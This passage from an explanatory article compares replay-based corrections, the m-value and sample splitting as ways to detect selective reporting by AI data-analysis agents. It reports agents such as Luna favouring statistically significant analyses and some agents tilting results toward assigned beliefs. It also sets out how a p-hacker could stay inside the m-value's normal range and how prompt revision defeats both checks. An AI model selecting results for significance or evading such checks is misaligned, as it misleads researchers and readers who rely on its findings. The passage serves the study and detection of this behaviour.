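The rates in the first two rows are close to the intended 5%, but each row has only about 100 datasets, so the true rates could plausibly be from 2% to 12%. The median multiplier in the first row was 19, so a typical finding would have needed an original p-value below about 0.0026 to stay significant.

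The error rate is also low partly because the method is conservative. In the simulated trials without an effect, Luna picked its original analysis again in 10% of the favourable subsamples and 0.3% of the others. For 19 of the 99 findings, no copy ever picked the original analysis, and the method treats these as not significant. A correction is most needed when the prompt is open-ended, but it is also imprecise then because the agent rarely makes the same choice twice.

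### Minimum wages and immigration

The same method gave much smaller corrections on two real datasets. One was the survey of 410 fast-food restaurants that Card and Krueger used in 1994 to study a rise in New Jersey's minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Luna compared New Jersey with Pennsylvania and reported that the rise had added about three full-time-equivalent jobs per restaurant (*p* = 0.025). The researchers then reran Luna on 3,000 subsamples of 150 restaurants. Luna picked the same analysis in 12.6% of the favourable subsamples and 7.2% of the others.

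Luna analysed the other dataset, on immigration and support for welfare, for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower, on a 100-point scale, where the immigrant share of the population was ten percentage points higher. In 1,000 replays, it picked this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others.

| Data and agent | Reported p-value | Multiplier | Corrected p-value |
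|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, Luna | 0.025 | 1.72 | 0.043 |
| Minimum wage, GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 1.98 | 0.053 |
| Immigration, Luna | 0.012 | 2.42 | 0.030 |

The immigration finding remained significant even at the upper confidence limit. Luna's minimum-wage finding was borderline, with an upper limit of 0.052. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which didn't favour significant results on the minimum-wage data, had a multiplier of almost exactly 1 and needed no correction.

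The immigration replays also separate bias toward the user's politics from bias toward significant results. When the researchers reran the think-tank request on the full data, 13 of 20 sessions led with the same negative finding. When the request came from a group that wanted less immigration, 11 of 20 did. The user's politics made no apparent difference, but Luna still favoured the analysis when it was significant.

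### What has to be true for the correction to work

The researcher must finalize the prompt before seeing the data. The agent must also have a reasonable chance of picking the same analysis again, and a prompt like "find me something interesting" may make that chance too small.

The agent must select results in a similar way in the subsamples and the full dataset, which is hard to guarantee. Suppose the employment programme reduced debt, with a z-statistic of 3 among all 2,000 participants. The agent would probably notice and might report debt instead of employment. In a subsample of 200, the average z-statistic would be only about 0.9, so the replays would seldom show the agent switching to debt. More replays would measure the agent's behaviour in small samples more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether it behaves the same way in the full dataset.

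The theory also assumes that each subsample is a small fraction of the data. The agent chose its analysis using the full dataset, and a large subsample may share the features that made that analysis attractive. In both real applications, the subsamples contained over a third of the restaurants or countries. A tenth of the 46 countries would have been too few for a sensible regression, but using such large subsamples makes the two corrected p-values less reliable than those from the simulated trials.

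Finally, the agent has to describe its analysis accurately and recognise a match. If the copies had wrongly declared a match in 10% of the minimum-wage replays that didn't have one, Luna's multiplier would have fallen from 1.72 to about 1.3, hiding much of the selection. Gunsilius and colleagues had Sol check Luna's matches for this reason.

The method also treats the p-value calculation as fixed once the agent has chosen a model and hypothesis. It would therefore only partly correct for an agent that tries several kinds of standard error and keeps the most favourable one. This could matter in practice, since the agents that Bertran and colleagues tested calculated standard errors in different ways.

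### Why an agent's own correction is not enough

Many agents already apply a Bonferroni correction or a similar one. After the minimum-wage analysis, Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. This appears stricter than the replay correction, which gave 0.053, but it depends on how many tests Sol happened to count in that session. On other subsamples, Sol counted anywhere from 6 to 194.

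A Bonferroni correction is valid only if the list of tests includes every analysis the agent might have reported on other data. Sol's list of 26 was too short, because at least a quarter of its replays chose an analysis that wasn't on the list, and all the replays together produced 129 different analyses. Correcting for the 26 was still enough to make the finding non-significant, and correcting for 38 of the 129 would have raised the p-value to 1.

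Even with a complete list of the tests run, a correction for the number of tests limits the error rate only on average. Suppose an agent reports the effect on employment unless the effect on debt has a p-value below 0.01, in which case it reports debt. If the programme does nothing, the agent reports debt in 1% of datasets, and all of those reports are false positives. Doubling the p-value to account for two tests doesn't prevent this, because the doubled value is below 0.02 and still significant at the 5% level. The overall error rate stays under 5% only because the agent rarely reports debt. The selection multiplier for debt is 100, so correcting for selection would turn a p-value of 0.006 into 0.6.

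Self-correction can also discard a real effect in one session and keep it in another. Gunsilius and colleagues looked at 49 simulated trials in which Sol reported the same analysis of a real effect. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and did not correct in the other nine. Its findings stayed significant in 30 trials, compared with 39 under a correction for how often Sol selected that analysis. Three of the uncorrected findings had p-values in the same range as the nine real effects that Sol's corrections discarded.

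### The price of replaying

Running the agent's finished program on a subsample costs almost nothing, but each replay requires a complete new agent session. At $1.68 per session, the cost in Miao and colleagues' study, 640 replays would cost about $1,075, and the 3,000 minimum-wage replays about $5,000. Gunsilius and colleagues needed three to five times fewer replays when they used a pilot batch to decide how many favourable and unfavourable subsamples to replay. The search itself might have cost less than two dollars, so correcting for it could cost hundreds of times as much.

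Sample splitting needs only one session and may detect effects nearly as well as the replay test. In the trial with the smaller effect, a planned test on all 2,000 participants would find the effect 79% of the time, and the same test on half of them would find it about 50% of the time. The replay test found it 49.5% of the time. For the larger effect, the half-sample test would succeed about 86% of the time and the replay test 88%. This comparison overstates how well splitting works, because an agent that explored only half the data would sometimes choose the wrong outcome. Still, a researcher who can set data aside has little reason to run hundreds of replays. Replaying is more useful when an agent has already used all the data.

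### The m-value

Miao and colleagues' m-value is the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. To calculate it, they find the share of plausible analyses with results at or above the reported one and the share at or below it, then double the smaller share. If 1% of plausible analyses gave a result at or below the reported one, *m* is 0.02.

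They estimate these shares with a procedure called the Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they pooled all the models fitted by the 40 agents in the persona experiment and by 20 agents with no stated belief. This gave over 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after an AI review for serious errors. The set cost about $100, and anyone can use it to assess other results on the same question. Unlike a hand-made specification curve, the procedure doesn't require listing the choices in advance.

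About 71% of the estimates in this reference set were negative. The middle 95% of z-statistics ran from -5.3 to 2.9, so an analyst could get a strongly significant result in either direction from the same data. On the effect scale, the middle 95% was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis.

Miao and colleagues then calculated *m* for 897 estimates from 42 human teams. Of these, 13.5% had an *m* below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01, compared with the 5% and 1% expected if the estimates had been random draws from the reference set. Among the statistically significant human estimates, 40% had an *m* below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant estimates. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting.

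The 13.5% shows that people's results were more spread out than the agents', which could happen without any p-hacking. Some of the extreme human estimates may contain errors, because they only needed a usable z-statistic, while the agents' specifications had to pass a methodological review. About a fifth of the human estimates used types of model that the agents never tried. The average team also contributed 21 estimates, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

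### When the best analysis is a rare one

A small m-value means that few of the sampled analyses agree with a result. Suppose a reference set contains 1,000 analyses, of which 980 omit an important confounder and find a large effect. The other 20 control for it and find almost no effect. Each of those 20 has an m-value of 0.04 or less, so the method would flag the only sound analyses in the set.

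This could easily happen with agents that share a habit, such as GPT-5.2's failure to remove outliers, which Huang and colleagues found. A person who correctly removed a faulty record might get a result outside the agents' range, and the m-value would be zero even though the person was right. A low m-value is a good reason to ask why the analysis differs from the others, but it isn't evidence that the analysis is wrong.

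The m-value also depends on who produces the reference set. Suppose 40 of 4,000 analyses are at least as negative as the reported result, so *m* is 0.02. Someone then adds 1,000 analyses from agents with a more extreme belief, and 200 of these are at least as negative. The share rises to 240 of 5,000 and *m* rises to 0.096, although the data and the reported analysis haven't changed.

Miao and colleagues rebuilt their reference set with Codex, running GPT-5.4, and the new set matched the original on whether *m* was below 0.05 for 93% of the human estimates. That is reassuring, but both models followed their assigned beliefs, and newer ones may not. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the persona experiment, Sonnet 4.6 again reported results that suited its assigned beliefs, but none of the Sonnet 5.5 or Luna agents reported a significant result in the direction of theirs. If personas no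 longer change what agents try, assigning them won't reliably produce a varied reference set.

A p-hacker could also use the m-value as a guide. With the immigration data, any z-statistic between -5.3 and 2.9 has an m-value above 0.05. A p-hacker could therefore report a z-statistic of -4 for a negative finding or 2.5 for a positive one. Both results would be statistically significant, and neither would look unusual.

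### What each method detects

Gunsilius and colleagues used 811 analyses from 60 Luna sessions to calculate an m-value for Luna's think-tank finding. About 12% of the analyses had a z-statistic at least as negative as Luna's -2.63, which gave *m* = 0.23. By this measure the finding was ordinary, but in the replays Luna was 2.4 times as likely to pick it when it looked favourable. Both results can hold because the m-value compares the finding with other analyses, while the replays measure how the result affected Luna's choice.

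| | Replay | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The data | The analysis |
| What stays fixed | The agent and prompt | The data |
| What a warning means | The agent's choice depended on the result | Few sampled analyses gave a result this extreme |
| What it misses | A poor analysis that the agent always picks | A significant result picked from the usual range |
| Whose work it can assess | An AI agent's | An AI agent's or a person's |

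Neither method reliably detects a person who revises the prompt after each result. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether the employment programme raised earnings, and the agent finds no effect. The researcher then asks about women only, then about women at each site, until the answer for the third site has a p-value of 0.03. If the last prompt names the outcome, the sample and the regression, every replay of that prompt will run the same analysis, so the multiplier will be 1 and the corrected p-value will still be 0.03.

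The m-value is little better. If the reference agents receive the researcher's final question, they will also analyse women at the third site, and the result will look typical. If they receive the original question about everyone, the result could look unusual only if it is more extreme than nearly all of theirs. A researcher could also replay each of ten prompts and publish the result with the smallest corrected p-value. If the ten tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

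A complete log of the prompts would show this search, but it wouldn't be enough to calculate a corrected p-value, because nobody can know how the researcher would have reacted to other data. Sample splitting avoids this problem because the researcher can revise the prompt as often as they like on the first half of the data, and a single test on the untouched half will still have a 5% false positive rate.
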